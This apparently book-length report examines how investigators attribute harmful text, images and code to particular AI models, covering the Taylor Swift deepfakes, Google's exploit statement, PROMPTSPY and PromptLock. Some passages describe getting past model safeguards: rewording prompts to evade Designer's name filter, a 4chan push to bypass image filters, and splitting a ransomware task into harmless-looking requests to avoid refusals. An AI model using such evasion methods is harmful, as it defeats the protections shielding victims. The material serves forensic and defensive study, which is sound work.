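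Only someone who has the training data and knows its order can run either version, and for a commercial model that is normally the developer. Repeating even 2% of a very large training run is expensive, but the developer could save the retrained copies and reuse them in later cases.

The method's main advantage is that it works on downloaded open-weight models, where users can switch off an ordinary watermark. The signal is in the weights and in the text the model writes, but fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, gradually weakens it. In the experiments with small models, the retraining test lost its power once someone had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as the original training run used. The developer also can't use a low p-value to tell its own model from a lightly modified copy on somebody else's computer.

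### Testing a suspected service

Sometimes investigators have more than a text. They may have found the bot that posts propaganda or the app that writes phishing emails, and can send it questions of their own. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, use such access to find which known models the suspected one derives from. Their method returns a set of candidates, since a model may have several ancestors:

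1. Give the same prompts to the suspected model and every candidate, and measure how different their answers are.
2. Check whether any candidate is closer to the suspected model than chance would explain. To estimate chance, shuffle the measured differences among the candidates many times.
3. If one is, move the closest candidate into the set and repeat the test with the rest.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

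Given enough prompts, the set is guaranteed to contain all the true ancestors with a probability of at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. With α at 5% and two true ancestors among 50 candidates, Qiu and colleagues found both in 96% of tests, and the average set contained 2.1 models. They used 100,000 prompts and models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The 95% guarantee limits the risk of leaving out a real ancestor, but a developer accused of making the bot's model is more worried about the risk of including a model that isn't an ancestor. That risk was low in Qiu and colleagues' tests, where the sets were usually small and accurate, but the guarantee doesn't measure it. The guarantee also can't help if the true ancestor isn't among the candidates.

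The method also can't identify the source of a single anonymous letter, because it requires sending 100,000 prompts to the model being identified. But returning a set of possible sources would be sensible there too. If the evidence can't separate Claude from a model trained on its outputs, naming both possibilities is more honest than naming only Claude.

Testing the service itself is worthwhile because its name may be misleading about which model it runs. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models give some numbers, colours and cities more often than others, and this pattern helps to identify them. The test could not distinguish one company's own-brand flagship service from an open-weight Qwen model. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, each happened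 7.3% of the time, so the test is better suited to raising a suspicion than to proving it.

### A proof that attribution can be impossible

Cebrian and colleagues argue that such methods face a limit that no amount of data can remove. They treat a model as the set of texts it can produce and ask whether an investigator who sees more and more of those texts will eventually settle on the right model.

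The simplest example from Cebrian and colleagues uses texts that contain only the letter x. One model can write a row of any length, and for every number k, another model can write rows of up to k letters. After seeing a row of 50, an investigator can exclude the models with a limit below 50, but infinitely many others remain. If the unlimited model is the true source, no finite sample can prove it. They see a parallel in fine-tuning, since someone could in principle train a model to produce exactly the texts seen so far and no others.

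An incident with three suspected models doesn't have infinitely many candidates. If the candidates are finite in number and can produce different sets of texts, the same theory says that identification is possible with enough data. But real models give almost every text some probability, so they differ mainly in how often they write it. For this case Cebrian and colleagues offer a new proof with only two models, which write n letters with these probabilities:

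model A: 0.75/2^n if n is odd, 1.5/2^n if n is even

model B: 1.25/2^n if n is odd, 0.5/2^n if n is even

Both models can write a row of x's of any length. The proof lets an adversary choose which texts the investigator sees and in what order, as long as every possible text eventually appears. The adversary can show one x, then two, then three and so on, and this list is the same for both models.

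The proof depends heavily on that adversary. If the investigator saw ordinary random outputs, half of model A's would have an odd length, compared with five-sixths of model B's. Suppose 17 of 20 outputs are odd. Each odd one favours B by 1.25 to 0.75, and each even one favours A by 1.5 to 0.5, so together they favour B by

(5/3)^17 × (1/3)^3 ≈ 219 to 1

Twenty short texts would be enough to tell the models apart with reasonable confidence. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling could reveal the difference in frequencies.

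A real incident falls somewhere between these two situations. Most offenders probably use the first or second draft, which is close to a random output. But someone could generate 200 letters with an open-weight model and send the one that sounds most like Claude. That person would be a weaker version of the adversary in the proof, and a classifier's measured error rate wouldn't apply to the letter they chose. The proof also concerns certainty in the long run, whereas a developer only needs enough evidence to make an error very unlikely. It doesn't rule out a watermark that makes a model choose words in a pattern that would be extremely unlikely without the key.

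Cebrian and colleagues also argue that there are too many possible models to check in practice. They counted 359 language models and 112 datasets by January 2025, and calculated that fine-tuning each open model on at most one dataset would allow more than 30,000 variants, a number that doubles about every six months, though most of these variants may never have existed. They estimate that testing a 100,000-token text against all the known models would take minutes on the world's fastest supercomputer. That is impractical for everything posted online, but may not be for one serious attack. The number of possible variants is more worrying for open-weight models, because an offender's private variant won't be on any list.

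### Models that learned from other models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Text from the student can then lead an investigator to the teacher's developer.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's style can depend more on what it was last trained on than on who built it. They trained two unfinished models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the same conversations generated by ChatGPT. Before that training, a classifier could tell the two models' text apart 96.5% of the time. Afterwards it managed only 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the reverse experiment, they trained two identical copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. The classifier then told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

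Modarres and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish teacher models from their students, with accuracy of 75% for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. The student could still resemble its teacher more than any other model did, because the classifier had examples from both models in each pair and only had to find some difference between them.

False attribution is a danger when the investigator has no examples from the student model. Sun and colleagues left each model out of training in turn to see which model the classifier would name instead. With Grok left out, it labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. At that rate, OpenAI would be blamed for about 83 of 100 threatening letters written by Grok, and the reason for the resemblance would make little difference. The result doesn't prove that Grok's developer trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Two companies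 may buy similar training data or reward similar answers, and much of the internet now contains ChatGPT's writing.

Desai and colleagues found that models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, which is a newer example of the same problem. Anthropic could reduce the risk by adding Kimi to its comparison and allowing the classifier to return "unknown", but it would have to keep adding new models as they appear. A log search is a better check, because a student's letter would be in the teacher's records only by coincidence. Claude's watermark should help too, although a student trained on a lot of watermarked text might in principle reproduce part of the pattern.

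Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models for mathematics using small add-ons called LoRA adapters, and varied the strength of each adapter. The more strongly they applied an adapter, the easier it was to distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original. Models with neighbouring adapter strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the classifier did little better than chance.

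There is no clear point at which a modified model stops resembling the developer's original. If somebody downloads a Llama model, adapts it slightly and uses it to write scam emails, Meta could truthfully say that it never ran that model, even if an investigator is right that the emails look like Llama's. Meta would need to say whether it is answering the question of who ran the model or whose model the text resembles.

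### Asking the chatbot

People sometimes paste a text into a chatbot and ask, "Did you write this?" The chatbot normally can't look up the answer. It can't search other users' conversations, and it can't check for its developer's watermark unless the developer has connected it to a detector. Some chatbots can draw on earlier chats in the same account, but those are the investigator's chats, not the suspect's.

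A chatbot asked whether it wrote a text answers by predicting a suitable reply. If the text is fluent and the question implies suspicion, "Yes, I wrote that" may simply be a plausible continuation. Suppose a chatbot says yes to 60% of the texts it wrote and 50% of those it didn't. If there was a 5% chance that it wrote a particular text, a yes would raise that chance only to about 5.9%. Asking again doesn't help much, because the same model would be reading the same text.

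An investigator does better to ask the chatbot whose style the text resembles. Desai and colleagues found that strong models can often answer this for texts from the largest companies' models. The chatbot then acts as a style classifier and, like any other style classifier, can confuse a student model with its teacher. Before relying on its answers, an investigator should test it on a few hundred texts of known origin, including some by people and by rival models, and count the mistakes.

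## The Taylor Swift images: trying to make the same picture again

A developer can also give the suspected model the same task and see whether it makes the same thing. Microsoft tried this in January 2024, after sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X suspended the account. Reporters linked the images to Microsoft Designer, a free tool that used OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3. Microsoft said it could not reproduce them.

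### The Telegram group and Microsoft's reply

Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes the first report by the news site 404 Media, whose reporters had seen the exact same images in a Telegram group a day before they spread widely on X. The group shared abusive images of women and used Microsoft's image generator as at least one of its tools. Platformer went further and stated that Microsoft Designer had created the images.

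The group's habits don't show which tool made a particular picture. According to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024), the research firm Graphika traced the images to a thread on the message board 4chan, where the first explicit image of Swift appeared on 6 January. The thread encouraged people to get past the safeguards of DALL·E, Designer and Bing Image Creator.

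AP's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reports that the detection company Reality Defender counted at least a couple of dozen different images. The company was 90% confident that diffusion models, the usual kind of AI image generator, had made them, but did not try to find out which ones. The images may have come from several tools, so an answer about one image might be wrong for another.

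Microsoft first told 404 Media that it was investigating, then told GeekWire that it was "currently unclear where these images originated" (GeekWire's *Asked about Taylor Swift AI deepfake images*). It later told NBC News that it had "not been able to reproduce the explicit images in these reports", that its filters for explicit content had been running, and that it had found no evidence "so far" that anyone had bypassed them. The company said that, out of caution, it had strengthened its text filtering and taken steps to "address the misuse of our services". DailyAI's *The industry and public react to Taylor Swift’s deep fake incident* (2024) prints the statement to NBC News in full.

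404 Media's reporters had tested Designer themselves before the change. According to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*, Designer refused to draw a well-known actress when they gave her name, but produced suggestive images of her after they reworded the request. Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes* reports that 404 Media later confirmed that the known loopholes no longer worked.

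The reporters' test shows that people could get round Designer's filter on names. It doesn't quite contradict Microsoft's statement, which was about filters for explicit content, because the test pictures were only suggestive. Closing the loophole wasn't an admission that Designer had made the Swift images, since a careful company would have closed it whichever tool had made them.

OpenAI denied that anyone had generated the images with ChatGPT or its programming interface, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, but did not explain how it knew. Even if the denial is right, OpenAI's model could still have made the images, because Microsoft ran the same model in Designer.

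The public evidence never settled whether the images were made with Designer, but some records state that they were, including the machine-written entry in the OECD's *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024). The AI Incident Database's *Significant Increase in Deepfake Nudes of Taylor Swift Circulating on Social Media* more accurately lists Designer's role as "alleged".

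### Why the same prompt gives a different picture

A diffusion model starts with a picture of random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. A random number generator produces the starting noise from a number called the seed. With a different seed, the same prompt usually gives a different pose, background and face. If the seed is a 32-bit number, each prompt has about 4.3 billion possible starting points.

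The prompt may also change, because many services have a language model expand the user's words before passing them to the image model, and the expansion can differ each time. If an investigator copies a prompt from a 4chan thread, the image model may therefore receive different text than it did when the original image was made.

Companies also update their models and filters, often without announcing it. If Microsoft ran its tests after strengthening Designer's filters, it tested a different system from the one people were using in early January. Microsoft didn't specify in its statement which came first. A developer that wants to reproduce an artifact should save a copy of the old system before changing it, and can still close the loophole for the public right away.

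OpenAI told GeekWire that it checks every generated image before showing it to the user, so a tester who gets no picture through the public app can't tell whether the model failed to make one or a filter blocked it. A developer can run the model with the filters off to see what it can make, then with them on to see what a user could have obtained. Microsoft did not disclose which test it ran, how many attempts it made or whether it had the original prompts.

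### What 500 failures would show

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − r)^n

With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, 500 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. Ruling out rare successes takes far more attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 500 attempts all fail | Chance that 3,000 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | Practically zero |
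| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 74% |

After 500 failed attempts and no successes, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.6%. People who treat making these images as a game may try often enough to succeed even at a lower rate. If 200 people make 50 attempts each, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about ten pictures.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that Designer made a certain picture, and that Designer would produce something like it once in 1,000 attempts with the right prompt. Assume also that every attempt would fail if another tool had made the picture, which gives the failures as much weight as possible. Then 500 failed attempts with the right prompt lower the chance that Designer made it to about 38%. If there is only a 50% chance that the testers used the right prompt, the same failures lower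 it to about 45%.

Testing one known technique is even less informative about the others. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, reported a weakness in DALL·E 3 on 1 December 2023, almost two months before the Swift images went viral. Microsoft and OpenAI each said they had tested the technique Jones described and it did not get past their filters. Jones maintained that the weakness was real. Even if the companies were right, they had ruled out only that technique, and the 4chan thread invited people to invent new ones.

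### What a success would show

Recreating a picture with a model is weak evidence that the model made the original if other models can recreate it too. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were also well-known diffusion models in 2024, and Stable Diffusion was available to download. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok had made nude deepfakes of Swift.

Suppose an attempt to recreate the picture with Designer would succeed 90% of the time if Designer had made the original and 60% of the time if another tool had. If the investigator starts with a 50% chance that Designer made it, a success would raise that chance only to 60%. The investigator should give the same prompts to rival models and compare how often each succeeds.

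The investigator also has to decide in advance what counts as a match. "A woman in a football stadium" is too loose, because almost any image model can draw that. If testers describe every detail of the artifact in the prompt, or upload the artifact as a reference picture, a capable model that had nothing to do with the original may produce a close copy.

An almost identical picture from an ordinary prompt would be much stronger evidence. But an investigator is unlikely to get such a picture by chance, even from the right model, because there are billions of possible seeds.

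### Replaying a stored request

A developer with good records can retrieve the prompt in the form the image model received, restore the old version of the model, and run it with the stored seed and settings. If the software and hardware are also the same, the result should be nearly identical to the original output, and the developer can compare it with the artifact.

When the log contains the output itself, searching it is simpler than a replay, but a replay also tests whether the log is genuine. In a dispute like the Tumbler Ridge case, where the company holds the evidence, a court-appointed expert could replay a sample of its records to see whether the model gives the logged answers. Keeping prompts and seeds instead of outputs saves space but does little to protect privacy, because the developer can regenerate the outputs.

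If the developer has the prompt but not the seed, it could in principle try every possible seed. At one picture a second, generating all 4.3 billion pictures would take 136 years on one processor, or about five days on 10,000. A developer might pay for that in an extremely serious case, but the search would work only if the prompt and the old system were exactly right.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a developer must record to replay a language model's answer exactly. The list includes:

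- the exact version of the model and the raw prompt
- the versions of the software and drivers
- the type, number and arrangement of the processors
- the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator
- the other requests that the system processed in the same batch.

Even a complete record doesn't guarantee an identical answer, though it helps explain any difference. Few companies are likely to keep one for every request.

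Replay can be easier on an offender's own computer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local language model handling one request at a time exactly repeats its answers when the seed is fixed. Some home image generators also save the prompt and seed in the image file. Police who seize a computer with the model still on it may therefore be able to run a better test than the company that released the model.

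### Why identical requests get different answers

At a "temperature" of zero, a language model's software makes no random draw and always picks the most likely token. The same prompt should then always give the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

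The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the experiment, gives this example:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the huge number, so it is lost. A language model does billions of additions for each token, and the errors are normally tiny. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may then be different.

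A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines finding that the order changes mainly because the batch size varies with the load on the server. The same threatening prompt could therefore get a different answer at 3 a.m., when fewer people are using the service, than at noon.

Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that their order doesn't depend on the batch. All 1,000 answers then matched, though the model ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. In each test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different answers, while the new mode produced only one. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs matched exactly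 across two machines with Nvidia's H100 chips.

These methods work only if the hardware and software stay the same. The EigenAI tests found small differences between the H100 and the older A100, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that an exact replay fails if the processor or software version changes. A developer that gets an inquiry a year later may have changed both.

One solution is to accept a close match. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) counts a rerun as a reproduction if its distance from the original is below a threshold chosen in advance, since an exact comparison would reject legitimate reruns. Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as in a log search.

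### Checking a text against a seed

Karvonen and colleagues developed a more precise check, Token-DiFR, which doesn't require the model to write the text again. They designed it for customers who want to know whether a provider is running the model it promised, but a developer could also use it to test whether a text fits a stored request.

The model gives each possible next token i a score ℓ_i. Many systems then add random noise g_i, which the seed determines, multiplied by the temperature T, and choose the token with the highest total:

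total for token i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

To check a text, the developer feeds in the original prompt and the text. At each position, it recalculates the totals and measures the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that actually appears. The gap is zero if the text contains the expected token, small if rounding changed a near-tie, and usually large if the text came from elsewhere. The developer then averages the gaps. Because each calculation continues from the actual text, one changed token doesn't throw off all the later comparisons, as it could in a full replay.

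With the right model and seed, over 98% of tokens matched. Karvonen and colleagues tested two models with about 8 billion parameters, limiting false alarms to 1%. The check detected a wrong seed, or a copy of the model compressed to 4-bit precision, with high accuracy after 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For a larger Qwen model running on mixed hardware, the standard version of the check could not reliably detect a small change in temperature.

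In these tests, a false alarm means rejecting a genuine output. For attribution, that would be a miss: the developer would wrongly conclude that its own model's text doesn't fit the record. False attribution is the opposite error, accepting a text from elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues did not measure how often texts by people or rival models pass, but their results with wrong seeds suggest that long ones rarely would.

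Suppose a 200-token letter matches the expected tokens at 196 positions. Even if a letter from elsewhere had an 80% chance of matching at each position, its chance of matching at 196 or more would be about 1 in 90 trillion, treating the positions as independent. Trying all 4.3 billion seeds would raise the chance of an accidental match to only about 1 in 20,000. These figures don't apply to a famous speech that the model has memorized, because each word is so predictable that almost any seed would produce it.

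The check is much less useful without a record, because the developer needs the seed and the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions the service added. Without the seed, a developer can measure how probable the text is under the model, but detecting some of the same changes this way can take five to ten times as much text. Outsiders can't run either check on a model whose weights are secret.

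Editing also causes trouble, because adding a word near the start of the letter moves every later token one place, out of line with its noise. The developer could try shifting the noise to realign it, or replay the request and compare the whole result with the edited letter.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that stores a compressed record of the model's internal calculations when it generates a text. It detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. But such a record only shows that the calculations fit the text. Someone could run a human-written letter through the model and get a consistent record, so the record is poor evidence that the model composed the letter.

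All these experiments used text models. The principle should also apply to image models, because the seed fixes their starting noise, but the error rates don't carry over.

### Images that nobody should make again

Successfully reproducing a sexual deepfake creates another one. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, a test of 3,000 attempts would produce, on average, three new sexual images of Swift without her consent. 404 Media's test raised the same problem on a smaller scale, because the actress in it was also a real person.

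Laws on explicit deepfakes of adults have mostly targeted sharing. VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* describes a bill, then in a US House committee, that would have punished people for sharing them without consent. In 2025 Congress passed a different law, the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing them without consent. That law probably doesn't cover a private test inside a company, but England and Wales have also made it an offence to create such an image without consent. A developer therefore needs legal advice for each country where it runs the test.

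A developer can often learn enough without making the image again. It can run the text filter alone to find out whether a prompt would have passed. If it needs to replay a stored request, software can compare the new image with the artifact, then delete the new image without anyone seeing it. For harmful text, Token-DiFR can check the existing words without generating more.

Images of child sexual abuse require a much stricter rule. US federal law prohibits producing or possessing them, including computer-generated images that look like a real child, and has no general exception for a company testing its own model. Deleting the image immediately doesn't undo the offence. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can make such images, because existing law prevented this testing.

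Without such authorisation, a developer should not attempt a reproduction or replay, even if it has the prompt and the seed. It can still search its logs for the prompt and compare hashes of its past outputs with a hash supplied by the police. In the United States, a provider that finds apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police.

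## AI-written attack code: saying that Gemini was not used

Microsoft said only that it had failed to reproduce the Swift images. Google went further in May 2026, saying it did not believe anyone had used its own model, Gemini, to create a piece of attack code. The statement appeared in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on how hackers use AI.

The code was an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was a "zero-day", meaning that the software's maker did not yet know about it. The exploit let anyone with a valid password skip two-factor authentication, the second login check, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. A criminal group planned to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack.

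### Two claims and one set of reasons

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals to find the flaw and write the exploit. It pointed to three features of the script, which was in the programming language Python:

- many explanatory notes (docstrings) that read like teaching material
- a "hallucinated" severity score for the flaw
- textbook formatting, including detailed help menus and a tidy block of code for colouring text on the screen.

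The invented score is probably the best of these clues. Security experts rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a standard scale called CVSS, usually when they disclose them, and nobody had disclosed this one. A criminal has little reason to score a flaw they are keeping secret, although someone hoping to sell the attack code might.

Google also argues that the flaw is the kind that language models are good at finding. The tool's programmer had written an exception that contradicted the two-factor rule. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and tend to miss such contradictions. But human reviewers find them too, and the style of a script shows only how someone wrote it. A person could have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the code.

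Google gives no separate reasons for believing that Gemini was not used. The phrase "based on the structure and content of these exploits" stands between that claim and the claim that AI was used, so it could apply to either. But the features that Google lists can support only the claim that AI was used. Suppose that 30% of AI-written exploits have these features and 1% of human-written ones do. An investigator who began with a 50% chance that AI wrote the exploit would then put it at about 97%. But if the features appear in 30% of the exploits written by each of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, they don't help the investigator tell which of the three was used.

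The claim changed as the news spread. The Hacker News (2026) reported "no evidence" that the criminals had used Gemini. A company can have no evidence because it searched thoroughly and found nothing, or because it never searched.

Google did not name the group, the targeted tool or the model it thinks the criminals used. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* did not name them either.

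### What a search of Gemini's records could show

Google may have had good grounds that it didn't publish. It can evidently read at least some Gemini prompts, because the same report quotes one from a hacking group called UNC2814 and describes how another group, APT27, used Gemini to develop software for managing a network of relay computers. But the report does not mention searching Gemini's logs for the exploit.

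A convincing search would look for text that few other users could have sent or received, such as the script's docstrings, the invented score and unusual function names. The targeted tool's name alone is a poor search term, because many administrators must have asked Gemini for help with such a popular program. Google could also search the prompts for the part of the tool's source code that contains the faulty exception. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw normally has to show it the code, and a coding agent sends the model the files it reads, even if the user never types the tool's name.

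The search should go back to the release that introduced the flaw, since nobody could have written the exploit earlier. It should cover the Gemini app, the API, Google's coding tools and its cloud service, though some of the older records may no longer exist.

Suppose Google initially thought there was a 20% chance that the criminals had used Gemini, and that its search would recognise 90% of the relevant records. If the logs covered 60% of Gemini's use, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 10%. With 95% coverage, it would fall to about 3.5%. Google could truthfully say "we do not believe Gemini was used" in either case, or even before searching, when the chance was still 20%. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the statement about how hard Google looked.

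Google has the same conflict of interest that OpenAI had in the Tumbler Ridge case, so the details of its search matter. Without naming the vulnerable tool, it could have said which services it searched, over what period, and whether it looked at prompts as well as outputs. It may have withheld these details to avoid telling criminals which services it can't see, but even a list of the services it searched would have made the denial more useful.

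Google could also privately give the script to Anthropic and OpenAI so they could search their own logs. A match that predated Google's discovery would identify a model that had worked on the exploit and make Gemini's involvement less likely, though it wouldn't rule it out.

### Pooled accounts, stolen keys and divided work

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a growing market in tools that hide who is using a model. One hacking group linked to China used Claude-Relay-Service, a program that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts, gets past identity checks and immediately cancels the subscriptions. Google doesn't report that the criminals behind the exploit used such tools, but they could have.

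How much damage this does to a search depends on whether Google starts from an account or from the text:

| Complication | Search of accounts linked to the group | Search of all records for the script |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or resold account | Probably misses it | Can find it, under the reseller's account |
| Stolen access key | Probably misses it | Can find it, under the victim's account |
| Cloud customer whose data Google can't read | May find the account but not the text | Misses it |
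| Work divided between several models | Finds only Gemini's part | Finds only Gemini's part, if that part resembles the script |

A relay hides the user, but Gemini still has to receive the request to answer it. Google's denial would be weak if it checked only the accounts it had already connected to the group. If it searched everyone's records for the script, pooling would matter much less for determining whether Gemini was involved. Pooling would still make the culprit harder to find, because one pooled account may carry the traffic of hundreds of strangers, and the investigator would have to read through their conversations.

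Stolen access keys can lead a developer to accuse the wrong customer. An access key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the developer knows which customer to bill. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects businesses to several AI models. Google warns that this could have exposed many customers' keys. If a criminal used a stolen key to write malware, the developer would log the requests under an innocent company's account, or might have no log if that company had zero data retention.

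Cloud services create a similar gap because the cloud provider may hold the records instead of the developer, as with Claude on Amazon's Bedrock. Google runs its own cloud, but a contract or encryption may still prevent it from reading a business customer's prompts. The customer could search its own records, but it would be hard to know what to look for while the targeted tool remains unnamed.

Criminals can also divide the work among models. They might ask Gemini to explain how the tool's login system works, ask Claude to find the contradiction, and use an open-weight model to write the script. It would then be true that Gemini did not write the script, but false that Gemini was not used. Google would find it hard to spot a harmless-looking question about a login system, and harder to connect it with the exploit. Google's claim covers both finding the flaw and turning it into a weapon, so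 its denial should too.

Even a confession might not establish which model the criminals used, because they may be sincerely mistaken. A reseller can advertise access to Gemini and secretly run a cheaper model instead. Bruckner's one-word tests were designed to detect this substitution.

### PROMPTSPY: malware that calls Gemini

Attribution is much easier when malware needs the model while it runs. In February 2026 the security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY, an Android program that gives attackers remote control of a phone. The malware tries to lock itself in the list of recent apps so that neither the user nor the phone closes it. The steps for locking an app differ between phones, so the malware sends Gemini a description of everything on the screen and a request for the next step. Gemini returns the coordinates of a tap or swipe, the malware performs it and sends a description of the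 new screen, and this repeats until Gemini returns confirmation that the app is locked.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTSPY sends its requests to gemini-2.5-flash-lite at Google's internet address. ESET also recorded the traffic between the malware and Gemini. These findings are far better evidence than a model's name in a code comment, which anyone could type, because Google's service answers the requests sent to Google's address.

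But this shows only that Gemini guided the taps. Another model, or a person, may have written the malware itself. ESET found debugging messages in simplified Chinese and concluded with medium confidence that the malware came from a Chinese-speaking environment.

Each request to Gemini needs an access key, which gives Google an account to investigate. ESET reports that the malware can receive a key from the attackers' server. Google says the program has built-in default credentials and that the attackers can replace its Gemini keys while it is running. The two descriptions are compatible if the server's key replaces a built-in one, but neither company says that it does.

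Google says it disabled "the assets associated with this activity". It doesn't say whether these were keys, accounts or servers, or how it found them. Blocking one key would achieve little if the attackers could send out another within minutes.

It would be better to search for the malware's instructions to Gemini. They begin with the same long passage each time, and only the goal, the phone's details and the screen contents change. Searching the API logs for that passage could find every key the attackers had used, with practically no false matches. It could also help show whether PROMPTSPY had any real victims. ESET had not seen it on its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept, though a website had apparently distributed it, which is evidence against that. The requests include the phone's model, so requests from many kinds of phone would point to real infections.

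Most of the private information in these logs would belong to the victims, since each request contains text from a victim's screen. Google could search for the fixed passage automatically and count the keys and phone models without anyone reading the rest.

### PromptLock: a model with no log at OpenAI

PromptLock also named its model, but OpenAI, which trained the model, had no log to search or account to close. ESET (2025) announced PromptLock in August as the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The program contained prompts instead of finished attack code. It sent them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, through Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own computers. The model wrote short scripts in the Lua programming language, and PromptLock ran them.

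The model ran outside OpenAI's service, though not necessarily on the victim's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, ESET said an attacker could avoid downloading several gigabytes by connecting the victim's network to a remote server that already had the model. Police who seized that server might find a log.

ESET found the PromptLock samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. It did not name an author, and it thought from the start that PromptLock was a proof of concept or unfinished work. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, ESET knew only that the uploader was in the United States.

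The uploader was a research team at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student, told CyberScoop that the team had put its prototype on VirusTotal during final testing. On 3 September ESET added that academic researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled PromptLock. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, security analysts had mistaken the program for real malware.

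ESET was therefore right about which model PromptLock used and right that the program was unfinished, but people who assumed that criminals had made it were wrong. The model's name in the code did not indicate who wrote the program. If someone had asked OpenAI in August whether its model was writing PromptLock's scripts, "yes" would have been a fair answer, but it would probably have strengthened the mistaken belief that criminals were using OpenAI's technology for ransomware.

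Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ransomware 3.0* that they chose open-weight models because cloud providers block requests for ransomware and may suspend the account. Criminals have the same reason to avoid hosted models, so a provider's logs cover less of the harmful code that AI writes.

The prototype would have been difficult to trace even on a hosted service. Raz and colleagues got past the model's refusals without special tricks, by giving it one task at a time and wording each like a legitimate request, so the model was never given the whole attack. A developer that stored only the traffic its safety classifier had flagged might have kept very little of this exchange. The scripts also differed each time the program ran, so a script recovered from one victim might not match anything generated for another. As with PROMPTSPY, the prompts inside the program would be better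 search terms than the scripts.

The researchers themselves had a log of every exchange with the model, which their prototype recorded so that others could check the results. Those records could have supported the team's claim of authorship if anyone had doubted it.

The model's name in the code is good evidence of which model was used, but not quite proof. Raz and colleagues built their program to work with any model that accepts a standard request format, and Ollama users can give a modified model any name they like. The program requests "gpt-oss-20b", but the server may supply a different model. To be certain, the investigator would need access to the server, or at least a good sample of its answers.

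Google's statement about the 2026 exploit mentions only Gemini. Google also releases a family of open-weight models called Gemma, and the criminals could have run one on their own machine, so no search of Google's logs could rule Gemma out. The statement therefore doesn't settle whether "Google's AI" wrote the exploit, and Google may well not know whether Gemma did.

### How well coding style identifies a model

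The only evidence Google published about the exploit's origin was the script itself, so Google's case depends on how reliably anyone can recognise AI-written code.

Researchers have had considerable success at telling a few known models apart. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on C programs and tested it on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. It identified the correct model 95.4% of the time. It also distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

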